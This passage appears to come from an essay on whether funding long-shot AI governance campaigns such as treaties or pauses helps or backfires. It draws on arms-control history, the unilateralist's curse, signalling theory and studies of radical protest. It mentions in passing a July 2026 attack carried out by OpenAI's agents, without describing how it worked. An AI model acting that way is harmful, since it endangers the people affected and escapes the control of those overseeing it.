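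Critics of Wittner's account offer other explanations. President George H. W. Bush said in 1992 that the administration had ignored "the nuclear freeze crowd" and succeeded through military strength, and the historian John Lewis Gaddis has taken a similar view. Wittner replies in *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament* that Gorbachev and two of his advisers denied that American power had intimidated them. Other historians argue that Reagan had wanted to abolish nuclear weapons all along. Beth Fischer, in a chapter for Gassert and colleagues, sees Reagan's arms build-up and his disarmament proposals as parts of one plan. His diary gives this reading some support. When Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 to eliminate all nuclear weapons by the end of the century, Reagan wrote that it would be hard to explain turning the offer down.

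The dates also make it harder to credit the freeze campaign with Reagan's proposal to eliminate intermediate-range missiles, the so-called zero option. He made it in November 1981, months before the campaign became a national force. Protest may still have mattered, because West European governments facing large demonstrations were pressing Washington to negotiate. In *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement*, Wittner traces the first signs of influence to a dispute inside the administration over those talks in early 1981. That dispute is stronger evidence of the European movement's influence than of Forsberg's.

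Soviet records are the best guide to the final step. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, Gorbachev accepted most of the zero option, but only as part of a package that would also limit Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for missile defences. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without a deal. Svetlana Savranskaya and Thomas Blanton, also writing in the volume by Gassert and colleagues, show that Soviet scientists then persuaded Gorbachev that the defences wouldn't work. On 25 February 1987 his adviser Alexander Yakovlev argued in a memorandum that Gorbachev had to sign a separate treaty on the missiles covered by the zero option soon if he wanted a larger treaty while Reagan was still president. The Politburo agreed the next day.

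Yakovlev argued mainly from the strength of the Republican right and the coming presidential election, not from the freeze. Activists did have a part in the debate, since the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov had spoken at a disarmament forum in Moscow that month or shortly before and called for separate talks, but the internal documents suggest that others were decisive. Reagan had his own reason to want a success, because the scandal over secret arms sales to Iran had badly damaged him. On this evidence, the movement very probably changed what the administration said and plausibly made it keener to negotiate, but its contribution to the treaty itself was indirect and could have been small.

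The campaign also had drawbacks. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped to instigate it, and although the FBI's findings did not support this, the claim made arms control more partisan. Maar argues that the Strategic Defense Initiative, which Reagan announced in March 1983, slowed the movement by offering another escape from nuclear fear. If Reagan launched the initiative partly to slow the movement, the campaign helped to create the obstacle that prevented a deal at the Reykjavik summit. But there is little evidence for that motive, and Reagan had for years disliked relying on nuclear retaliation.

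The INF Treaty had the intrusive inspections that the biological convention lacked. Even so, a Soviet document from October 1987 shows officials planning to declare a range of 400 kilometres for a missile, although a modified version could fly 600. The deception made no difference because Gorbachev had already agreed to destroy that missile. Much deeper cuts followed in the early 1990s. From 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of developing a banned missile, and it withdrew from the treaty in August 2019. The treaty also left China free to build such missiles, which gave both members a reason to resent the agreement.

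### Patterns, and how far to trust them

The campaigners mostly missed their main goals but saw smaller ones met. Szilard got American secrecy but not an international pact. Opponents of nuclear testing got cleaner air, but the tests continued. Supporters of the nuclear freeze saw the superpowers scrap one class of missile while keeping most of their arsenals. By contrast, supporters of the Biological Weapons Convention got the ban they wanted on paper, but the largest violator went on building weapons. The Baruch Plan achieved neither its main goal nor a smaller one at the time.

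In three cases, a proposal that had failed became useful when circumstances changed. Breit revived Szilard's scheme as France fell. Negotiators returned to the partial test ban after the Cuban crisis, less than a year after the Soviet Union had rejected it. The zero option was agreed just over six years after Reagan proposed it in 1981, when many observers thought he expected a refusal. Campaigners controlled none of the events that made these proposals viable, so the value of preparing a text depends on how likely such an event is. Suppose a shock that makes agreement possible has a 10% chance of occurring in the next decade, and a finished draft would raise the chance of agreement after it from 20% to 25%. The draft would then raise the overall chance of agreement by half a percentage point. It would add nothing if diplomats could write an equally good one in the fortnight after the shock.

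False assurance was worst when a treaty had no means of checking compliance. Inspections reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Iraq hid a weapons programme despite inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The test ban created a milder form of false assurance because its success made the remaining danger less visible.

Five cases can't show how common these outcomes are. These efforts are famous partly because they achieved something or failed on a grand scale, so forgotten failures are missing here too. The cases are not independent, since the same two governments dominated four of them and the memory of each effort shaped the next. The number of successes also depends on when we judge them. The INF Treaty looked like a lasting achievement in 1988, as did the ban on biological weapons in 1975. A funder can use these histories to decide which partial successes and harms to include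 in the calculation, but estimating their probabilities requires evidence from a wider and less selective set of cases.

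## How an effort can make things worse

A treaty campaign wins allies, irritates officials and changes how people talk about AI, even if nobody ever signs the treaty. When an effort is unlikely to achieve its goal, side effects like these can easily matter more than the goal itself.

### How much backfire a long shot can bear

Leaving aside partial successes and opportunity cost, an effort lowers risk on balance only if:

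Chance of backfire < marginal probability × risk the goal would remove ÷ risk a backfire would add

In the worked example's central case, the $20 million campaign adds 0.3 points to the chance of the agreement, the agreement would cut risk by 8 points, and a backfire would raise risk by 0.2 points. With these figures, the campaign lowers expected risk only if its chance of backfiring is below 12%. That limit falls to 1.2% if the campaign adds only 0.03 points to the agreement's chance, and to 0.12% if it adds 0.003. If a backfire would do as much harm as the agreement would do good, the limit equals the marginal probability, which is 0.3% with the central figures.

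A harm can also be certain but too small to measure. If the campaign distracts officials from other safety work and so raises the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 20.024%, that cancels everything it gains by making the agreement more likely. But a side benefit of the same size would double the campaign's value, so small side effects are not a reason to reject low-probability efforts in general.

The limit tightens when the goal becomes less likely to be achieved but the side effects don't shrink. This could happen if a group switched from demanding a reporting law to demanding a worldwide ban and provoked at least as much opposition. Being one of many donors doesn't tighten the limit. A $7 gift adds very little to the chance of success, but it adds proportionally little to the chance of backfire, so the ratio stays the same.

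### Power in the hands of the enforcer

Carlsmith's main worry about restraining AI is that it could concentrate power. Within one country this is manageable, because a regulator can stop or approve a technology without controlling it. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, certifies aircraft but doesn't build them. Rival states have no neutral regulator, and each would expect the other's inspectors to pass on its secrets. They could get around this by merging their projects, or one country could become strong enough to impose limits on the rest. Either could leave the most powerful AI systems under a single authority.

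In late 2025, Helen Toner, who leads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Wiblin about a similar tension. A few developers can coordinate more easily than many, and governments can regulate them more easily. But if keeping the number small averts disaster, a very small group will hold an extremely powerful technology, which has historically been bad for everyone else. Toner doesn't want to spread the technology as widely as possible either, and she admits she doesn't know how to find the middle ground.

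In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), AI researcher Nora Belrose argues that even an effective worldwide pause would do more harm than good, because the institutions needed to enforce it would make permanent global tyranny more likely. Such a tyranny could count as an existential catastrophe, so a funder should weigh a pause's effect on that risk together with its effect on the risk of extinction.

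The usual reply is that unrestrained development also concentrates power, in whichever company or government gets ahead. Carlsmith adds that a state that doubts the danger of losing control of AI may still want limits, to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. He suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and setting an expiry date on their powers. The danger of concentrating power depends on the kind of restraint. A world authority with its own AI project gains a great deal of power, while a company that stops development alone gives nobody new powers of enforcement.

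### Ground lost to less careful developers

Belrose thinks a real pause would probably cover only some Western countries. In her scenario, the least cautious researchers go to work for laboratories in countries that haven't paused, some of them remotely. Illegal laboratories inside the pausing countries rent computers abroad, and other governments try to attract investment while their rivals are paused. AI development then continues with less attention to safety than before.

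Democracies could also lose their lead through an international agreement that gives authoritarian states time to catch up or access to secret methods. Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too unwilling to admit this trade-off. In *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a 2025 interview by 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, gives another reason to care about the lead. A country that is far ahead can offer to slow down without fearing that it will lose the race if its rival cheats once, whereas if the two are level, whichever cheats could win.

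Some supporters of a pause say the lead doesn't matter, because they expect any winner to lose control of its own AI. Toner told Wiblin that the contest with China may have no finish line, in which case being slightly behind at a given moment would not decide the future. Falling behind therefore does the most harm if people can control very advanced AI and a small lead in building it is decisive.

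*Contra Leicht on AI pauses* (2026) records a dispute over which kind of pause campaigners would get. Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, expects a "second best" version that binds only the United States and lacks export controls. His critic replies that the national security establishment would oppose a one-sided pause, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one. Leicht answers that this would require officials powerful enough to delay a popular measure for months or years, but not powerful or interested enough to block it entirely.

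Leicht's fear also applies only if campaigners can make a pause popular but can't influence its terms. A commenter pointed out that the moratorium on data centres then proposed in Congress already included a clause on export controls. However, such a clause may not survive negotiation, and Leicht argues that verifiable controls would take a long time to set up. A funder backing a campaign for an international pause should therefore estimate the chance of a one-sided pause separately and decide whether it would count as a partial success or a backfire.

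### What happens when a pause ends

Belrose's main argument is that people make complex systems safe by building them, seeing what goes wrong and correcting it, and that a pause would limit alignment researchers to doing this with existing models. In 2023, that meant GPT-4 or weaker. She compares this with the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when researchers had no general system to study and produced theories that she considers mostly useless or misleading. Her argument is weaker now because a pause would leave researchers with far more capable systems, and the attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 suggests that those systems have serious faults to study.

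She also fears an overhang, a build-up of unused computing power that causes a sudden jump in capabilities when a pause ends. Most of the pause proposals she examined did not cover chip research. She assumes the computing power a given sum buys doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow sixteenfold during a ten-year pause. If governments then lifted every limit at once, developers could train much more powerful models straight away, leaving little time to notice and correct mistakes.

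In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023), Heninger looked for similar jumps in other technologies and found none. Discussion of the essay turned up a partial case in land speed records, but the gain didn't last. A commenter on the AI Impacts blog objected that in many other fields the bottleneck was research on the technology itself. In AI, the bottleneck might be computing power, which keeps getting cheaper during a pause.

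But a pause would probably hold back more than one input to AI progress. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* points out that it would also reduce investment in infrastructure and the number of people entering the field, which would slow progress after the pause. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* adds that impressive systems attract more researchers, who then build better systems, and a pause would interrupt this cycle.

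The possible size of the jump depends heavily on the assumptions. One reply to the essay against overhang risk imagines a three-year pause during which Nvidia releases three generations of chips, each four times as good as the last, so that the same money buys 64 times as much computing power. At Belrose's rate, it would buy only 2.3 times as much after three years. The 64-times figure looks too high for a three-year pause, because recent generations of Nvidia's consumer chips have come about two years apart.

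A critic of Belrose agrees that pausing temporarily and then removing all limits would make a jump more likely, but calls this version of a pause a straw man. Carlsmith favours limits that continue at each new level of capability and relax only when developers meet a safety standard. Belrose expects politics to prevent such an orderly exit, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and governments would face pressure to end it quickly. The dispute is therefore about how competent and patient governments would be, as well as about chips.

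Leicht worries more about losing favourable conditions than about a jump. He thinks a pause would scare off investors and push developers towards methods that need fewer chips. The next attempt at advanced AI might then be a secret government project that doesn't depend on a supply chain that democracies control.

Even a pause that ends smoothly has a downside, because nuclear war and engineered pandemics remain possible in the meantime. Carlsmith uses a rough figure of 0.1% a year for existential risks other than AI. If safe superintelligence would eliminate those risks, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. He thinks that reduction would be easy to achieve for the first few years but perhaps not for decades.

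### Making enemies and attracting rivals

Almost everyone who works in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, but in AI, whatever someone tries to do, some coalition is trying to do the opposite. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that this makes it easier to turn people against a cause by annoying them, and that he had heard many stories of people doing good safety work who alienated someone important.

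*AI scares and changing public beliefs* takes climate change as a warning. As the evidence and expert opinion converged on human causes, half of the public became more sceptical of them. Strong evidence can therefore fail to prevent polarisation, but this case doesn't show that campaigners caused it, since politicians and industries had their own reasons to resist. A funder needs to estimate how much polarisation a campaign would add to a dispute that would happen anyway.

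That is also where Leicht and his critic disagree. Both expect a popular movement against AI whether or not people worried about extinction take part. The critic wants those people to join and steer it. Leicht thinks they would have too little influence to get the precise policies they need, and that taking part would damage their reputation. Experiments on protest can test part of this disagreement.

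Warning people about AI's power can also make them want to build it. Eliezer Yudkowsky is a leading proponent of the view that advanced AI will probably kill everyone. In February 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had made many people interested in building it, helped DeepMind get funding, and played a critical role in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly taunting him, and similar companies might have appeared anyway. This danger is probably smaller now, because governments already know that AI matters.

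A specific policy can still provoke a rival, and the US export controls on chips are an example. Toner told 80,000 Hours that by 2015 at the latest, China assumed that US hostility would force it to make its own chips. She therefore thinks the controls on chip-making machines did little to change China's attitude, and that the controls on chips had some effect, though its size is debatable. Her centre did some of the research behind the machine controls, so she is not a neutral judge, but she is right to count only the hostility that the controls added.

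### False assurance

Partial success can be dangerous if people mistake it for full success, as some governments did with the ban on biological weapons. Similarly, an alignment method might work fairly well and persuade people that the problem is solved, or it might fail after drawing researchers away from a better approach. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that even alignment research could do great harm in either of these ways.

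Wei Dai (2025) argues in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that solving some safety problems does predictable harm. A legible problem is one that company leaders and officials can understand, so they are unlikely to release a system until the problem appears solved. An illegible problem is obscure to them, so they may release the system anyway. Solving a legible problem therefore brings the release forward and leaves less time to work on the illegible ones. If this is right, some successful safety research makes catastrophe more likely, and making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

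One commenter doubted that leaders would wait for obvious flaws to be fixed before releasing a system. In 2025 the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". If leaders release flawed systems anyway, fixing an obvious flaw helps without speeding up the release. Another reply, which Wei Dai attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, is that researchers may have to solve legible problems before they can solve obscure ones.

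A third response was that people should be suspicious of any argument that something shouldn't be improved because others might react badly. Wei Dai answered that developers of more capable AI could defend themselves the same way. His argument is most convincing for a flaw that is delaying a release, and a funder can often check whether it is by asking the company.

### The climber who is certain to fall

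Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, present a more general argument against safety measures. They imagine a climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to help her grip. The chalk would let her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her would only make her injuries worse. The corresponding argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will occur. The paper's example of a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
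2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures increase how powerful we should expect AI to be when it first fails.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

Together these premises imply that people shouldn't make AI safer. Cappelen and colleagues offer this as a puzzle and ask supporters of safety work which premise they reject. Optimists reject the first, because they expect safety to improve faster than the danger grows. Others reject the second, because they hope to limit the damage when a failure comes. "Holists" reject the third or look beyond it, because they think what matters is the total effect over time, not just the first failure.

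The paper points out, against the optimists, that safety depends on fallible people and devices, which limits how reliable it can become. Near-perfect safety also requires precision, while causing damage doesn't. Using AI to improve safety might not help enough, because even if safety usually stayed ahead, one brief lapse could be disastrous, and a later lapse would be worse.

Safety measures can increase expected deaths even if they make failure less likely. Suppose that without them, an early failure is certain and would kill 10,000 people, and that with them, any failure would come later and kill a million. The measures then save lives on average only if they reduce the chance of failure to below 1%. More generally, they have to lower the chance of failure by a larger factor than they raise the damage.

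But this comparison leaves out what happens after the early failure. A climber who breaks her ankle may give up climbing, whereas AI developers may rebuild and reach the same dangerous level with less safety research done. People may also learn from less harmful failures, as the calls for a slowdown after the July 2026 attack suggest. The argument is also much weaker against a pause, which is more like persuading the climber to stay where she is. It would apply if development resumed faster after the pause and reached a more dangerous level before the first failure.

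### When one actor is enough

One person or group can carry out some harmful acts alone. An activist group can stage a stunt that discredits the whole movement, or a researcher can publish a dangerous method. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described this problem as the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose ten groups are each able to do something harmful, and each has a 10% chance of misjudging it as good. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so there is a 65% chance that at least one will act. With 30 groups, that chance rises to 96%. Even though each group is fairly reliable, the outcome depends on the most optimistic one. If the groups all rely on the same information, their errors overlap and the chance that someone acts is lower.

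The best remedy is for the groups to share their evidence before anyone acts. If they can't, each can consider why the others have held back and treat their inaction as evidence against acting. They can also agree to follow a majority vote. If at least six of the ten groups must approve, the chance that the harmful act goes ahead falls from 65% to about 0.015%.

The drawback of these remedies is excessive caution. Suppose an unusual idea is good, but each of ten groups, judging independently, has only a 30% chance of recognising this. If any group may act alone, the chance that someone will try the idea is 97%. If six must approve, the chance is 5%. Long shots are often ideas that most informed people doubt, so a strict rule of deference would block many of the good ones as well as the bad.

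The history of nuclear secrecy shows that deferring to others can help or hurt. It would have kept Joliot's team from publishing in April 1939, but a little earlier Szilard might have abandoned his campaign for secrecy if he had deferred to respected colleagues. A sensible compromise is to require wide agreement for irreversible acts and let groups experiment alone when the possible damage is small.

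Agreements between states usually have the opposite problem, because one government's mistaken pessimism can block a good treaty if every major power has to sign. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies more to the campaign for a treaty than to the treaty itself.

### When nobody knows whether an effort helps

Karnofsky doubts that anyone can be confident of improving the very long-term future. He told 80,000 Hours that a given AI project probably has only just above a 50% chance of helping rather than harming over that timescale. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, thought 60% was reasonable for some projects judged over the next few decades. Karnofsky largely agreed that narrower aims allow more confidence.

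If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, a project with a 60% chance of helping and a 40% chance of harming is worth 20% of its possible benefit on average. One with a 51% chance of helping is worth only 2%. Many small projects together are safer than a single one. If 10,000 independent projects each have a 51% chance of helping, there is about a 98% chance that the helpful ones outnumber the harmful ones. This no longer holds if the projects rely on the same mistaken theory.

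Uncertainty about distant effects doesn't always matter. In 2016 Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex cluelessness. Helping a stranger across the road involves the simple kind. It might change who meets whom, and so who is born centuries later, but there is no reason to expect these effects to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out when we calculate expected value. Complex cluelessness arises when there are specific reasons to expect good effects and specific reasons to expect bad ones. A treaty on AI might prevent extinction, but it might also entrench a tyranny, and there is no obvious symmetry that lets us ignore both possibilities.

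Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about cluelessness, argues that any precise weighing of such effects is arbitrary. The $20 million campaign could come out as lowering or raising the risk of catastrophe, depending on the inputs. If the evidence doesn't favour one set of inputs over another, then on his view there is no good basis for choosing a central estimate. He thinks the right conclusion in that case is that the campaign is not better than doing nothing, not worse, and not exactly as good either.

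A common reply is that doing nothing has unknown effects too. If the funder stays out, other people will decide how AI develops, and their decisions could also lead to extinction or tyranny. This is correct, but it shows only that inaction isn't a safe default, which DiGiovanni can accept. To justify acting, the funder still needs some reason to trust the central estimate. The funder could make the estimate more trustworthy by asking a narrower question, such as whether the campaign will reduce deaths among people alive today. The answer would still be uncertain, but it would depend less on guesses about distant centuries. However, a funder who cares mainly about those centuries would not have answered the question that motivated the campaign.

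### Tests to run before starting

Before starting, a funder should ask how easily someone could undo each likely result. A legislature can repeal a reporting law, but if a campaign draws a government's attention to the military value of AI, nobody can reverse that. An expiry date makes it easier to take power back from an enforcement agency, though a pause that expires on a fixed date could release an overhang. Giving a government new powers "just in case" also carries risk because, as Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours, nobody knows who will hold those powers later or how they will use them.

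The funder should also consult people who would notice harms that supporters might miss. For the $20 million campaign, these could include legislative staff from both parties, a specialist on Chinese policy and researchers who oppose a pause. Each should estimate the chance of backfire separately, before any discussion, so that the first speaker doesn't influence the rest. If several of them put the chance well above the campaign's limit of 12%, the campaign needs a different design or strong evidence of partial successes.

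A small trial can reveal common side effects. The campaign might spend its first $1 million in a few legislative districts and compare opinion there with similar districts elsewhere. But trials are poor at detecting rare harms. If each trial had a 5% chance of causing a serious backlash, there would be a 36% chance of seeing none in 20 trials. Some harms, such as a foreign government's reaction, may appear only when a campaign becomes large enough to matter.

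The funder should write down in advance which warning signs would lead it to change or stop the campaign. One sign would be support for AI regulation falling sharply in one party while it rises in the other. Another would be sponsors dropping the international provisions from a bill while keeping the domestic pause. The funder should also decide who has the authority to stop the campaign, preferably someone whose job doesn't depend on continuing it.

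## What an attempt signals, even when it fails

The $20 million campaign for an agreement on advanced AI will probably fail, but people will still draw conclusions from it. Voters may conclude that AI is dangerous, or that the people who worry about it are cranks. Legislators will see how many colleagues backed the proposal and whether it hurt them politically. Rival governments will revise their view of how seriously the country takes restraint. Researchers, whose advice the campaigners need, will judge whether the campaigners describe the evidence fairly. The same event can win over one of these audiences and put off another.

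### Cheap and costly signals

A signal is an action from which others infer something they can't observe, such as whether a government means what it promises. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 30% chance that a government sincerely intends to limit its AI projects. Otherwise, the government is bluffing to get the rival to slow down. Being believed is worth 8 to the government whether it is sincere or bluffing. A government loses nothing by promising restraint in a speech, so a bluffer would do it too, and the rival's estimate stays at 30%.

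Now suppose the government passes a law that imposes a penalty of 12 on it for breaking the promise. A sincere government will keep the promise and avoid the penalty. A bluffer would lose 12 to gain 8, so it won't pass the law, and a rival that sees the law pass can infer that the government is sincere. With a penalty of only 5, a bluffer would pass the law too, and the rival would learn nothing. Real signals usually fall between these two cases. If one bluffer in five would pass the law anyway, the rival's estimate of the chance that the government is sincere rises to 68%.

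*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a commitment credible. They can tie their hands, by arranging to suffer at home if they don't follow through, or sink costs, by paying up front, as when they mobilise troops. A government could sink costs by fitting its data centres with monitoring equipment before any treaty exists. Sincere and bluffing governments would pay the same for the equipment, so installing it is convincing only if being believed is worth more to the sincere one. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek) adds two more types of signal and tests all four in experiments. Each type could improve credibility when the costs were high. Reducible costs, which are like a deposit the sender can recover by keeping the promise, could do so even when the costs were low.

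The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for hostile states to begin reducing tensions. One side announces a conciliatory step in advance, takes it alone, and invites the other to respond. It keeps taking such steps for some time even if the other side doesn't respond. Each step must be small and reversible enough to be safe. Belfer Center's *Bold initiatives reduce tensions* links the idea to President Kennedy, who knew Osgood's book. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states held back, and the test ban treaty followed in August.

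Kennedy gave up fairly little with his step, because the United States had just finished a large series of tests. Osgood's method often has this weakness, since a step that is safe to take alone usually involves a loss small enough for a bluffer to accept. Repeating the steps helps because the losses add up. If each step loses a bluffer 2 points and being believed gains 8, a bluffer who is believed after three steps comes out ahead, but one who needs five comes out behind.

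Campaigners, too, can send signals that require little sacrifice. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes how AI ethics researchers reacted to the 2023 public letters that warned of extreme risks from AI or called for a pause. Some pointed out that prominent signatories ran the companies that could have paused. Those executives gave up little by signing, and critics suspected that they wanted to shape regulation in their own favour. Hundreds of researchers had signed the pause letter early on, but according to *Why They're Worried* (2023), public attention went to a few famous names, such as Elon Musk. A researcher who gives up a well-paid job over safety, or a legislator who votes against a major donor, sends a more convincing signal than someone who only signs a letter.

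### Do extreme demands help moderate ones?

A radical flank is a group whose aims or tactics are more extreme than those of the rest of its movement. It could make the moderates look reasonable by contrast or discredit them by association. Some supporters of pause campaigns count on mandatory safety testing sounding mild next to a worldwide halt.

*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people in total, one about animal rights and one about climate change. Participants read about one activist group and then about a moderate group, which the researchers described identically to everyone. The first group had either moderate or radical aims, and used either moderate or radical tactics. In the climate experiment, the radical aim was to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The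 radical tactics included damaging company property and throwing stones at employees' cars.

In two experiments, radical tactics by one group increased support for a moderate group by about 0.14 standard deviations. In the climate experiment, average support for the moderates rose from 69.3 to 73.2 points. Radical aims sharply reduced support for the group that held them but had no significant effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Most pause campaigners combine a radical aim with peaceful tactics, so on this evidence their demand makes milder proposals neither more nor less popular.

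The design made a contrast between the two groups more likely, because participants read about them in quick succession and no opponent tried to persuade them that the groups were the same. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, therefore looked at a real campaign. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil spent a week disrupting the M25, the motorway around London. YouGov surveyed the same 1,415 people before and after. Social Change Lab, which ran the study, reports in *Radical tactics can increase support for more moderate groups* that support for the more moderate Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

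A flank effect can explain only part of that rise. Each one-point increase in people's awareness of Just Stop Oil was associated with a 0.09-point increase in their support for Friends of the Earth on the survey's scale. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, which would explain about 0.02 points of the 0.06-point rise in average support. The UN climate conference, held at the same time, may explain much of the rest. Greater awareness of Just Stop Oil was not associated with greater support for climate policies. If anything, people who already disliked moderate climate groups became slightly less supportive of those policies.

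Other studies found more harm. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff's *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements* reports three experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests. Tactics such as blocking traffic and damaging property reduced support because people identified less with the movement. In a survey experiment with 8,001 French citizens, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* found that more extreme protests reduced support more, both for the activists and for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, and did not benefit a moderate group.

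Recent studies disagree about whether disruptive protests also reduce support for the cause. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund and colleagues tested 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, and found that extreme protests hurt the activists but not support for climate action. Joly, Wagner and Carstens (2025) found that people disliked obstruction, but it had no significant effect on their support for the protesters' goals. In *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects*, Vandeweerdt showed people real news articles about British protests, drawn from a random selection of 100. The preliminary results were weak and mostly favourable.

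The fullest study of a whole campaign, *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026), found that the group's three years of protests against new oil and gas licences had little effect on public opinion in either direction. Only 16% of the public viewed the group favourably, but concern about climate change barely moved. Opinion turned against a ban on new licences in mid-2023 and had recovered by early 2025. The shift came mainly from Conservative voters, who probably responded more to the government's arguments about energy security than to the protests. The campaign helped make licences a political issue, but ministers also used it to justify tougher protest laws.

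The evidence shows that disruptive tactics usually make the group that uses them less popular. Their effects on moderates and on policy are small and could go either way, so a funder's central estimate for a flank effect should be close to zero.

### From climate to AI

Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reported that some AI safety activists want to use the climate movement's tactics. The climate results apply only partly to AI safety, because people can't contrast two groups unless they have heard of both. In the M25 survey, 92% of respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, whereas the largest protest by the campaign group PauseAI, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people.

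Opinion on AI is also less settled. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, start from the observation that AI has not become strongly polarising. A protest may therefore have fewer committed opponents to provoke, but an early blunder could do more to shape opinion of the whole movement.

Opponents can also tie moderates to extremists, a tactic that the experiments by Simpson and colleagues didn't include. In Britain, a Conservative minister called the Labour Party the "political wing of Just Stop Oil". After a violent attack in 2026, Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* noted that the man linked to the attack had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but a group with open membership can't fully control whom the public associates with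 it.

### Asking for too much, or too little

People who agree about the danger of AI still disagree about whether to demand a halt. Some argue that asking for the impossible makes a group look unserious and uses up the limited attention and goodwill that officials will give it. Others reply that a group misleads people about the danger if it asks for a reporting law while believing that only a halt would be enough. If every respectable group does this, no politician will hear anyone respectable propose a halt.

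Polls contradict the first argument if "impossible" means unpopular. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) found that 71% of Americans surveyed in 2023 supported public campaigns to slow AI development, and 71% supported regulation to slow it. These figures probably overstate the demand for a slowdown, because only 49% said that development was too fast. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 86% of 1,007 likely US voters wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and that majorities in both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation.

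But a popular policy can still be a low priority. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem. A politician loses few votes by ignoring an opinion that voters hold weakly. The argument about political capital is about legislators, so polls of the public can't settle it. Some evidence from Britain counts against the argument. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* credits a three-person team at the campaign group ControlAI with using extinction risk to persuade over 100 parliamentarians to publicly back AI safety measures. Frankness about the danger evidently didn't end those conversations, though safety measures are easier to support than a halt.

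The same polls weaken the claim that modest requests make it impossible to call for a halt, since most Americans supported a slowdown in 2023. They don't show whether people infer from a modest request that the danger is modest, which could happen even if slowing AI is popular.

Tests of messages give the cautious side better support. Trippenbach and colleagues tested several themes on 1,063 people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while jobs and children did best. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. Human extinction scored 14 out of 100 on an index of willingness to act, compared with 58 for job losses and 100 for environmental harm. Some of the first study's researchers work for a foundation that campaigns on AI, but the trial came from a different organisation and reached the same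 result for extinction.

The evidence does not show that warnings of extinction backfire. Trippenbach and colleagues describe concern about loss of control as steady at around 60%, while the essay on extinction risk cites a fall from 67% to 36% in two years. Differences between the questions could explain the gap. The essay also cites experiments with 10,800 people in which stories of existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms.

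The order of the points in a message may matter more than whether it mentions catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one story appealed to men and women of both ideologies. It began with present problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the July attack by OpenAI's agents, and ended with future catastrophe. These were focus groups, so the finding is only suggestive, but it suggests a way to resolve much of the dispute. A group can open with a recent incident, ask for a law that might pass this year, and say plainly that it thinks a halt will be necessary. That way it misleads no one, and the smaller request doesn't depend on the larger one.

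A campaign can test whether that candour reduces its access to legislators. It could send half of a set of legislative offices a request for a reporting law, send the other half the same request with a sentence supporting a halt, and compare how many in each group agree to meet. Tests on the public are cheap as well. Social Change Lab's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* budgeted $13,175 to recruit about 1,600 participants for message experiments, less than a thousandth of the cost of the $20 million campaign.

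### Counting a signal once

The expected value formula already includes the effects of most signals. If publicity makes the agreement more likely, that effect is part of the 0.3 points the campaign adds to the agreement's chance. If publicity helps a weaker law pass, that effect is part of the 10% chance of partial success, and if it hardens opposition, that is part of the 5% chance of backfire. A signal needs its own entry only if it changes something these figures don't cover.

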